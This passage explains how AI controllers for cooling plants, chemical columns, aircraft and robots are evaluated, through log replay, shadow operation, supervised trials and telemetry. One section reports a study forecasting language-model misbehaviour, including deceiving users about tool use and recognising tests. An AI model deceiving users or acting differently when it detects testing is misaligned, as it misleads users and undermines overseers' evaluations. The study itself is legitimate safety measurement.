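The log is more useful if the old controller sometimes did what the new one would do. Off-policy evaluation uses these overlaps to estimate the results of a new policy. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing a command based on the plant's state.

Suppose the old controller chose each day's setpoint at random, with 7 °C on 80% of days and 8 °C on 20%. The plant used 1,000 kWh on a 7 °C day and 900 kWh on an 8 °C day. A new controller would choose 8 °C on 60% of days. The log has too few of those days, so the analyst counts each one three times (60/20) and each 7 °C day half a time (40/80). For 100 logged days, the estimate is

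(20 × 3 × 900 + 80 × 0.5 × 1,000) / 100 = 940 kWh per day.

This method, importance sampling, also works for runs of many decisions. Let G_i be the result of run i, such as its energy use, and let π(a | s) be the probability that a policy chooses command a in state s. With n runs in the log, the estimated value of the new policy is

V = (1/n) Σ w_i G_i, where w_i = the product over all steps t of π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

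The estimate requires coverage, which means π_old(a | s) must be above zero wherever π_new(a | s) is. If the new controller sometimes chooses 9 °C and the old one never did, this condition fails because the log has no 9 °C days to weight more heavily. The recorded state must also include whatever influenced the old choice. If operators chose 8 °C only on dry days and the log omits the weather, the estimated effect of the setpoint will include the effect of the dry air.

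Plant logs rarely meet these requirements. Most plant controllers follow fixed rules, so in any given state one command has a probability of 1 and all the others have 0. The method can then evaluate a new controller only if it would have issued the same commands as the old one.

Long runs can make the estimate unreliable even when coverage is complete. Suppose that at each 15-minute step the old controller left the setpoint alone with a probability of 0.90, and the new one would do so with a probability of 0.99. The ratio is only 1.1 per step, but a run of 100 steps (about 25 hours) with no setpoint change has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The new controller would produce such a run 37% of the time, while the old one did so about once in 37,600 runs, which is less than once a century. A log of ordinary length will probably contain no such run, so the estimate will miss more than a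 third of the new controller's runs. If the log does contain one, that run will dominate the estimate.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance of this estimate grows exponentially with the length of the run. The estimate is correct on average over many possible logs, but an owner with only one log can get an estimate far from the true value.

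Other methods avoid multiplying ratios. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, trained a neural network to predict the chance that a robot would eventually succeed after taking action a with inputs x, written Q(x, a). For the last step of a recorded attempt, the network learns the actual outcome. For earlier steps, it learns to match its own prediction for the next recorded moment, assuming that the new controller chooses the action there:

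Q(x_t, a_t) ≈ Q(x_{t+1}, a′), where a′ is the new controller's choice at x_{t+1}.

Repeating this passes information about outcomes back from the end of each attempt to its beginning. The method doesn't need the old controller's probabilities, which robot logs rarely include.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that stacked blocks, using a log of 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by another controller. The three new controllers had true success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81%. The estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true value, compared with 10% to 25% for three simulators that predict video, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This is impressive for a method that never runs the new controller. The log still needs enough examples of the situations the new controller will face, as a simulated test with five tasks in a row showed. The method estimated a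 95% success rate for the first task, close to the true rate of 96%. For completing all five, it estimated 54% when the true rate was 76%, because the log had fewer examples of situations that arise late in the sequence.

Having many examples of every situation may not be enough either. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this with a maze of two identical-looking lanes. The first move leads to an unknown lane, and gates along the way put the traveller into a known one. The old policy visits both lanes often, but it usually passes through a gate, which erases the effect of the first move. The new policy never uses a gate, so its result depends entirely on the first move. For a 90% chance of a correct verdict, an analyst needs 43 recorded runs of the old policy if each has 4 steps, and 143,982 if each has 24. Seven runs of the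 new policy would be enough at any length.

Jajoo built the maze as a worst case, but a cooling plant could have a similar problem. If operators return the setpoint to 7 °C every evening, the log might contain hundreds of hours at 9 °C in all kinds of weather and still not show whether moisture builds up in the building over a full week at 9 °C.

Owners who plan ahead can collect better data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how to choose actions now so that the log will be useful for judging future policies. Using examples from recommendation systems, it finds a trade-off between taking actions that already work well and trying others that a new policy might take. In a cooling plant, operators could vary the setpoint at random within a range they already consider safe, and record the probability of each setting. That would fill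 gaps between 7 °C and 8 °C, but collecting data at 9 °C would require a trial on the live plant.

### What recorded drives predict about driving

Self-driving research has compared open-loop and closed-loop scores more thoroughly than any other field. The traditional open-loop score measures how far a planned path lies from the one a human driver took on a recorded trip. A 2023 challenge based on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, also tested planners in closed-loop simulation. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that most entries did well on the recorded trips and much worse in closed loop. The planner that ranked first in open loop performed poorly in closed loop. Another group then showed that, on a different dataset, a small network could match the best open-loop scores using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

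*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a score that checks whether a four-second plan causes a collision, leaves the road, or makes too little progress, instead of measuring its distance from the human driver's path. This score tracked closed-loop results better than nuPlan's older open-loop score, although the other cars in NAVSIM still follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. In 2025, researchers at Waymo found that open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures well among models of the same design, but not across different designs.

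*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared published results for eight planners using Spearman's ρ, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 for a perfect match. The NAVSIM and closed-loop scores had a ρ of 0.90. The correlation between the traditional distance error and the closed-loop score, tested on seven planners, was too weak to distinguish from chance.

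SafeDrive was one exception. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which barely lowers the score over four seconds. Over a whole route, a slow car can miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. Of the separate open-loop scores, progress predicted the closed-loop score best (0.83). Collision avoidance predicted it worst (0.45), partly because all eight planners avoided nearly all collisions, so the collision score alone would be a poor basis for choosing among them.

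A correlation of 0.90 across eight planners is encouraging, but the closed-loop scores came from the driving simulator CARLA. The study therefore shows that a test on recordings of real trips predicts the results of a more resource-intensive test in simulation. No planner drove a real car in either test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on recorded trips and one in which other road users react.

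Robot arms show a similar pattern. In *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), Huang, Zheng and colleagues measured how far 27 controllers' actions differed from recorded demonstrations. The correlation (ρ) between this error and success in simulation was −0.61, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Among five controllers that differed only in the amount of training data, ranking by error nearly reversed the order of their success. Most of the error came from moving the arm between objects, where many paths are equally good. When Huang and colleagues counted only the critical moments, such as the grasp, and allowed for small differences in timing, ρ improved to −0.87. For the cooling plant, this suggests scoring a replay on humid afternoons and sudden load changes, because an average over the year would mostly reflect mild nights when almost any setpoint is fine.

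### Shadow operation

Shadow operation runs the AI on live data but only logs its commands. This exposes the AI to problems that a replay usually leaves out. Live readings arrive late, out of order or not at all, and the AI's server may be slow when the plant is busiest. A replay can hide that delay by waiting for the AI to finish before moving to the next reading. Shadow operation also uses new data, so developers cannot have adjusted the system to do well on it, as they can with last summer's log. If the AI also predicts the next hour's humidity under the existing controller, engineers can check those predictions against what happens.

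The AI's own commands still have no effect. Suppose it proposes raising the setpoint from 7.0 °C to 7.5 °C. The water stays at 7.0 °C, so the AI makes the same proposal 15 minutes later, and by the end of the day the log contains 96 of them. On the live plant, the AI might have stopped at 8 °C or gone on to 12 °C, and the shadow log would look the same in both cases. An agent that remembers its earlier commands may also conclude that the chiller isn't responding and propose a more drastic change, unless the developers tell it which setpoint is in force.

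The path from the AI to the equipment also remains untested, including whether the chiller's controller would act on the command.

Agreement rates can mislead owners. If the operators leave the setpoint at 7 °C for 95% of the time, a system that always proposes 7 °C agrees with them 95% of the time even though it is useless. The disagreements matter most because they are where the AI would save energy or cause trouble, but owners cannot tell which from the log. Engineers can review each disagreement, but their verdicts are expert opinion rather than measurements.

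Shadow operation, like simulation, is therefore more useful for ruling a system out than for approving it. For example, a reply that misses its deadline is a fault regardless of how the plant would have responded.

### Forecasting a language model's behaviour from old conversations

The largest published test of replay as a forecasting method used chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another AI model then grades the new replies for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will behave badly after release.

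OpenAI's team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4. The team publicly registered its forecasts and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. After the release, it improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely before release. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), omits this detail.

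Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies might have been forecast as 15 or 6.7. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

A simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one, did about as well overall. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not better on average. It was more useful for the behaviours a developer most needs to know about, those whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and beat the simple forecast on eight of those 11.

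The method is also useful for testing models that can recognise a test. When asked to tell real use from testing, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the items in standard test sets. Tests that replay real plant data might similarly be harder for a language-model controller to recognise than invented scenarios.

Chat is much easier to test by replay than a plant is. Williams and colleagues replaced only one reply per conversation, so the new model never had to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. A grader can often judge a reply by reading it, but can't tell from the command "9 °C" what the humidity will be in three hours. The study also had about 700,000 replies sampled from a two-week period, mostly from unrelated conversations. An AI that adjusts a chiller every 15 minutes makes 1,344 decisions in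 two weeks, and each affects the next. Even with that many replies, OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a serious plant failure should be rarer than that.

The errors were largest where the replay differed from the live service. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the difference came from generating the replies with different software, a mismatch they have since corrected. They consider tools a deeper problem, because a tool's answer depends on things that change, such as files and websites. For coding agents, they had another language model imitate the tools' answers. When they gave that model the original files, past tool answers and read-only access to network services, a separate model could no longer distinguish the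 imitated sessions from real ones.

In chat systems, the closest equivalent to a plant is a tool that changes something. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that when the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before release, it replaces any tool that could alter an account with a stand-in that returns a plausible answer. These tests catch malformed requests but not delays, lasting changes or side effects, which make up almost all of a plant's response to a command.

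A plant team can still register forecasts too. Before a live trial, it could feed the new system a year of recorded measurements and count the commands that exceed a limit, arrive late or are issued despite an alarm. It could then file the expected rates with someone outside the team and compare them with the rates observed when the commands reach the chiller.

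## Supervised trials on working equipment

In a supervised trial, the AI controls the plant while an operator or a conventional controller is ready to take over, so engineers can measure the humidity at a 9 °C setpoint instead of predicting it. What they learn depends on how much the AI is allowed to control, what they compare its performance with, how long the trial lasts and how often the operator or conventional controller has to take over.

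### Two cooling plants on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most openly documented trials. An AI controller called BCOOLER controlled the chilled-water plants at a university and at a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic, for three months each. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the building management systems. BCOOLER used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own commands. The problems the team met still exist, although BCOOLER is old by AI standards.

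Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose values for 12 variables. At one site, these variables included the water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow of the pumps, and how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. (Cooling towers are the outdoor units that release the building's heat.) This is much wider authority than changing a single setpoint, but conventional controllers still held each target. Rules based on expert advice and old data, rather than the neural networks, decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller must not start and stop more than once every two hours.

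Each decision took four steps:

1. The software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 limits on commands, such as a chiller temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C).
2. Ten neural networks predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They predicted the plant's energy use and 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water supply.
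3. The software discarded any combination that seemed likely to break one of those 24 limits.
4. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

The ten networks had the same design and data but different random starting values, so the spread of their predictions gave a rough measure of uncertainty. With μ for the average prediction of a measurement, σ for the standard deviation across the networks and u for the upper limit, a combination survived the third step if

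μ + ασ ≤ u, with α set to 1.

Suppose the supply water has to stay at or below 7.2 °C and the networks' average prediction is a peak of 7.0 °C. The software adds σ to that prediction, so it keeps the combination if σ is 0.1 °C, which gives 7.1 °C, and discards it if σ is 0.3 °C, which gives 7.3 °C. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, BCOOLER favoured promising combinations that the networks disagreed about, to learn what effects those combinations would have.

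The safety margin helps only when the networks' predictions differ. Ten networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor can all make the same wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that BCOOLER's commands stayed within limits, but found it impossible to guarantee the same for future measurements. Those measurements would stay within limits if BCOOLER's predictions were correct, and the engineers made manual adjustments where that was not enough. In practice, BCOOLER kept them within limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be tighter than the plant needed.

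Trane's conventional controller ran the plant by default, and the building management system accepted BCOOLER's commands only after an operator turned on a switch. The building management system made its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it on. It returned the plant to the conventional controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no command, which happened when the limits contradicted one another. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off, after which Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

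### Learning on the real plant

The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so the live trial had to supply training data as well as evidence. At first the engineers trained the networks on less than a year of records from the conventional controller. That controller followed fixed rules and many of its settings never changed, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the plant's measurements alone. The predictions fitted the records well but were useless for choosing commands.

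The engineers found the fault by changing one input setting at a time and checking whether the networks' predicted energy use changed as cooling experts expected. They turned a few dozen of these expected relationships into an automatic test, and used its score as the main basis for deciding whether to put a new version into service. Their remedies included giving the networks fewer inputs and training them only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, even though the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much. The team thus filled the gaps in the old log by trying new settings on the real plant.

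BCOOLER also changed throughout the trial, because the engineers retrained it every day. Its cumulative savings rose over time at one site. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and autumn weather may all have contributed, but they could not separate these causes. The published savings therefore come from a series of slightly different controllers, and the last may have been better than the average.

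### How the team measured the savings

BCOOLER and the conventional controller alternated daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once every two weeks. The analysts excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

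BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. These figures are far more credible than a before-and-after comparison like the one in the Thai chiller study. The conventional controller was also a fair baseline, because the team had tuned it while preparing the buildings. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant. That is probably right, but an owner could get the benefit of the tuning without buying the AI.

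The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when there is more choice about which equipment to run. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the team took the varied weather as a sign that the results would hold across the year. BCOOLER also beat the conventional controller in hot weather, but by less, so the percentage saved depends on the climate. If an AI saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, a trial with 80% mild hours would show a saving of 13%, while a summer with 80% hot hours would yield 7%.

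One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water was supposed to be no warmer than 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F water in the pipe. This worked, but if a technician later corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting could send out water 2 °F too warm until the networks learned otherwise. The team did see sensor readings jump after recalibration during the project, and it cites such changes as a reason why old data was not enough.

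Everyone who reported these results worked for a company that built the AI or supplied the building systems. The trials did not cover a full year at either site, or ordinary service after the specialists left. The specialists' extensive work during the trials, which included relaxing limits and repairing faulty data, also contributed to the results.

### A distillation column that ran for most of a year

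Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, gave its AI narrower but more direct control of equipment. The trial took place at a JSR chemical plant, on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The separation was difficult because two of the substances had similar boiling points, and rain or snow could upset it by suddenly cooling the air. Conventional automatic control had not managed this, so experienced operators set the valves by hand around the clock. The AI took over that job. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), it controlled two valves on the column, which was used for butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber.

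According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers gathered several kinds of evidence before letting the AI control the plant. They built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the AI learned its control model there. They then checked the model against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, in a form of shadow operation, they ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Finally, they connected it to the valves, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The whole project took 18 months, and the first trial lasted 35 days.

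That trial ran continuously for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The AI had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level, keep the product within specification, and use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Yokogawa reports that the AI did all three, that JSR shipped the product, and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The word "basically" makes it unclear whether operators ever stepped in. The trial also took place entirely in winter, and 840 hours without trouble can rule out only fairly frequent failures.

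After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and continued into 2023. By then the plant belonged to ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's synthetic rubber business. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI ran for almost a year in all without problems, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023, the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the AI. This second period is stronger evidence than the first, winter trial because workers had modified the plant during the shutdown and the same control model still worked afterwards.

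The evidence is also stronger because the model stayed the same. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Smart control, real impact* that it resumed work without retraining, so each month of operation added to the evidence about one controller. BCOOLER's engineers, by contrast, replaced the controller every day, so each day's results applied only to that day's version. However, a fixed model cannot adapt if the column slowly changes, so someone has to watch for declining performance.

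The reported steam saving is harder to assess than the stability. Yokogawa reports a 40% reduction compared with manual control, but a footnote limits this to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Donepudi and colleagues describe it as a 40% cut in steam for the whole controlled column. If maintaining the level took a quarter of the column's steam, Yokogawa's figure would mean a saving of only 10% for the whole column.

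The trial also compared the AI with earlier manual operation rather than alternating the two. Production rates, raw materials and weather may have differed between the two periods, and the modifications made during the shutdown may also have affected the result. A 40% change is probably too large for these differences to explain fully, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much they do explain. Alternating the AI with manual control for a few weeks would have given a better estimate, but it would have required bringing back the manual work that the AI was supposed to end.

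### Later installations and the search for independent data

The same AI method has since been used at a much larger plant. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses chemicals called amines to wash these gases out of natural gas, then cleans the amines with steam for reuse. The engineers again trained the agents in a simulator and relied on the existing control system's safety functions. They introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the process.

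In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, and operators intervened manually far less. Yokogawa said at the time that a detailed evaluation was still in progress. The announcement did not include the length of the comparison or the number of interventions that remained, both of which would matter to another plant's owner.

None of these accounts includes independent measurements. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) attributes the Fadhili news to Yokogawa. Donepudi and colleagues all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, and the Japanese government subsidized the first column trial. The customers' statements deserve some weight, because ENEOS Materials has to sell what the column produces and had a year to notice any harm the AI did to the product. A customer's decision to keep a controller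 is good evidence that it works acceptably, but poor evidence for any specific percentage claimed for it.

In November 2026, Yokogawa announced a new version of its CENTUM control system that includes the AI. Le Fil IA reports that the AI is now a standard function and runs inside the field controller, alongside the conventional loops. In the earlier arrangement that Donepudi and colleagues describe, the AI ran on a separate station and exchanged data with the control system. The change removes a communication link that could fail, but the AI and the conventional loops now share a controller, so engineers need to test whether a fault in one can disturb the other. The wider release makes the AI easier to buy but does not show that the trial's results hold for other columns, which will have different valves, mixtures and disturbances.

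### A fighter aircraft and a humanoid robot

Aircraft trials show how much a system can change after it leaves the simulator. In August 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 2022, AI systems from the same research effort began flying the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can control it. By September 2023, one of these systems was flying mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, at up to 1,200 miles per hour and within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft.

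The AI controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres, and safety pilots on board could switch it off. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won, so the public evidence is more about safe flying than combat skill.

Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The total may include new abilities as well as corrections, so it doesn't directly measure the sim-to-real gap. However, DARPA's programme manager acknowledged after the first flights that the results differed in some ways from those in simulation. The changes also mean that the flights did not all test the same software. Changes made before the eleventh flight, for example, could have introduced a fault that was absent from the first ten.

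Robots with learned controllers are now also reaching production lines. On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. The model was one of two that ran Apollo 2, Apptronik's humanoid robot, in a trial on Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while the other moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

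This result comes from working factories, unlike most results for robots of this kind. According to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). However, the result applies to one task. In other tests of the same model, success rates were 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

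At 1,000 operations a day, a 96% success rate means 40 failures a day, or 10,000 over a year of 250 working days. With two eight-hour shifts a day, that averages one failure every 24 minutes. The effect on the factory depends on what counts as an operation. If each operation handles one bracket and a container holds ten, the chance of filling a container without an error is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, assuming errors are independent.

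How much the failures matter also depends on whether anyone notices them. If the robot drops a bracket and calls for help, and a worker takes two minutes to fix the problem, 40 failures take up 80 minutes of labour a day. The robot may still be worthwhile. But if it leaves a bracket in the wrong position without calling for help, the next worker may fit that bracket to a car. If all 40 failures were like this and later checks caught 95% of them, two a day would still get through. A factory therefore needs to know how many failures were silent, which an overall success rate does not show.

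The number of attempts matters too, and Google DeepMind did not disclose it. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 87% to 99%, or 11 to 135 failures a day. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would be 94.6% to 97.0%, or 30 to 54 failures a day. Google DeepMind also did not disclose the length of the trial or the pace of the line, so it is unclear whether the robot could keep up with production.

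### How to design a live trial

The trials differ most in what the developers compared the AI with and what they reported about people stepping in:

| Trial | Comparison | Interventions | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooling plants | Conventional controller on alternate days | Causes described, without a count | AI developers and building-system supplier |
| Distillation column | Earlier manual control | "Basically" none in the first 35 days | Supplier and plant owner |
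| Fadhili gas plant | Not described | Far fewer than before, without a count | Supplier, with a statement from the owner |
| X-62A | Human pilot in another F-16 | Safety pilots never switched the AI off in the dogfights | The agency that ran the programme |
| Mercedes-Benz lines | None reported | Not reported | AI developer |

The owner of an office building could do better than most of these without great expense. Suppose the owner has 80 days to test an AI that adjusts the chilled-water setpoint between 7 °C and 9 °C. The simplest fair method is to pair neighbouring days and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair goes to the AI. Strict alternation is nearly as good, but staff know in advance which controller will run each day and may, with good intentions, save awkward maintenance work for the conventional controller's days.

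A trial with more pairs of days can detect smaller savings. Suppose energy use on paired days typically differs by 15% for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as weather and occupancy. The standard error of the average difference is then 15/√n percentage points for n pairs. With 40 pairs it is 2.4 points, so a measured saving of 9% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. A one-week trial has only three pairs and a standard error of 8.7 points, about as large as the saving. Sorting the hours by weather and load, as Luo and colleagues did, reduces the unexplained variation and gives a more precise estimate from the same number of days.

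One-day periods may be too short to show some effects. Daily switching will hide a week-long build-up of moisture because the conventional controller will dry the air every other day. The extra energy it uses to do this will also make the AI look more efficient than it is. Weekly switching would reveal the build-up but leave only five pairs of weeks to compare. A sensible compromise is to measure the saving with daily switching, then run the AI continuously for two or three humid weeks to check comfort.

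The owner should write down the stop criteria before the trial starts, because once it is running, it's easy to dismiss each incident as a special case. The criteria might require a return to the conventional controller if humidity stays above 65% for 30 minutes, if the chiller trips, or if the AI misses two decisions in a row. The owner must also specify who may restart the AI and what that person must check first.

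The end date also needs to be fixed in advance. A savings estimate rises and falls during a trial, so a supplier who can stop at any time can stop at a peak. If the estimate has varied between 6% and 12% and the supplier ends the trial on the day it reaches 12%, the reported saving will be misleading even though it was measured correctly.

The AI's authority should widen in stages. It might be restricted to setpoints between 7.0 and 7.5 °C for two weeks, then allowed up to 8 °C, and allowed up to 9 °C only after it has performed well on some humid days. The Fadhili engineers added sections of the process in stages, and the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres before it flew head-on at another aircraft. Good results at one stage justify trying the next but don't predict its outcome. For example, almost any controller would keep the building comfortable between 7.0 and 7.5 °C, so success in that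 range wouldn't show that the AI can manage 9 °C.

The safest way to handle software changes is to freeze the AI during each stage and start a new count after any change. This isn't possible for a system that retrains daily, so its trial tests the retraining procedure instead of a particular controller. That procedure then has to stay fixed, and it should include a test that each new version must pass before it takes control, like the one BCOOLER's engineers built.

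Every intervention needs a record of the time, the person, the reason, the state of the plant and the command the AI would have sent. Without these records, readers can't tell how much a success rate depended on operators' help. Suppose the AI is in control for 40 days. It keeps the building within its limits unaided on 32 days, succeeds on six only because an operator takes over at midday, and fails on two. The owner could report a success rate of 95% by counting the rescued days, or 80% by counting only the unaided ones. The lower figure is a better estimate of how the AI would perform unsupervised, though it may be somewhat too low, since a cautious operator will sometimes take over when the AI would have recovered by itself.

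When an operator takes over at midday, the afternoon's energy use should still count in the AI's results. If analysts drop those afternoons or credit them to the conventional controller, they remove the most difficult hours from the AI's record. Suppose the AI saves 12% on the 32 unaided days and nothing on the other eight. If every day would otherwise use the same amount of energy, its saving across all 40 days is 9.6%, but a report based only on the unaided days would give 12%.

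Supervision is one of the trial's conditions, and the owner should reduce it in stages too. An engineer who reads every command before it takes effect will catch mistakes that a night operator watching six other systems will miss. The last weeks of the trial should therefore run with the building's normal staff on their normal shifts, and the AI's developers should stay away unless called.

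## Telemetry from long operation and how much it can prove

Once a trial ends and the developers leave, people have to judge from the plant's telemetry whether the AI still works. The telemetry covers more hours and more kinds of weather than any trial, but few people look at it closely, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in it.

### When readings are evidence of an effect

Telemetry is evidence that an AI improved a plant only if the measurement is independent of the AI and of the path its commands take. In the cooling plant, an energy figure that the building software calculates from the compressor's commanded speed is partly a record of the command, whereas a meter on the electricity supply measures the electricity used. A humidity logger with its own battery and memory keeps recording when the building network fails.

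Sensors need calibration because a small error can be as large as the effect being measured. Engineers use the water flow and the difference between the return and supply temperatures to calculate the cooling delivered. If that difference is 5 °C and one sensor has drifted by 0.25 °C, the calculated cooling is wrong by 5%. An AI that improved efficiency by 5% could then appear to have improved it by 0% or by about 10%, depending on the direction of the drift. The meters and the record of who was in control also need synchronised clocks, or some of the energy used under one controller will be attributed to the other.

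The comparison with another controller usually ends with the trial. An owner can continue it on a smaller scale by running the conventional controller on one randomly chosen day in ten. If the AI saves 9%, this costs about 0.9% of the energy bill, and the owner can see whether the saving is shrinking.

### How a failure can look like a success

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and operators took this to mean the valve had closed. It stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. A "command accepted" status in a building system has the same weakness, since it would appear even if the chiller's valve were jammed.

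A stuck sensor can be just as misleading. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stopped moving at about 3 a.m. while the tank was still filling. The display showed a steady, safe level until the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. A separate high-level switch that should have stopped the flow wasn't working either. British investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the preceding three and a half months. If an AI had controlled filling using that gauge, its telemetry would have shown the level within limits even as the tank overflowed.

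Software can catch some stuck sensors because their readings stop showing the usual slight fluctuations. Checking readings against a physical balance, such as an energy balance, catches more faults. If the chiller removes 500 kW of heat from the water and uses 100 kW of electricity, about 600 kW has to leave through the cooling towers. If the tower instruments show only 540 kW, at least one measurement is wrong, even if each looks plausible alone.

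Deliberate falsification is harder to catch. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security analyst Ralph Langner describes how the Stuxnet malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and played them back in a loop during its attack. The operators' screens looked normal while the pressure in the centrifuges rose.

Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, proposes protecting sensor readings with a hash chain like the one for replay logs, but a reading falsified before it enters the chain would still get a valid hash. Digitally signing each reading inside the sensor would make that tampering detectable, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had put an ice pack against a temperature sensor.

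A digital twin can also mislead its owner as it drifts away from the plant. Addington measures drift as the distance between the state the twin predicted and the state that followed:

D(t) = ‖S_{t+1} − Ŝ_{t+1}‖.

When D(t) exceeds a threshold, a person has to approve an update to the model. This is a sensible alarm, but the "actual" state comes from sensors. If engineers calibrate the twin with the same faulty sensor, the twin and the measured state can agree closely while both are wrong.

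Drift is a particular problem when the twin supplies the baseline for savings. Suppose the twin predicts that the old controller would have used 1,000 kWh today, and the plant used 880 kWh under the AI, for a reported saving of 12%. But a tenant moved out in spring and nobody updated the twin, so the old controller would have used only 900 kWh. The true saving is about 2%. Singh and colleagues point out that connecting the twin to the plant also gives attackers new ways in, through its data feeds and communication links.

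### What a clean record can show

Suppose that the telemetry is sound and shows no failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

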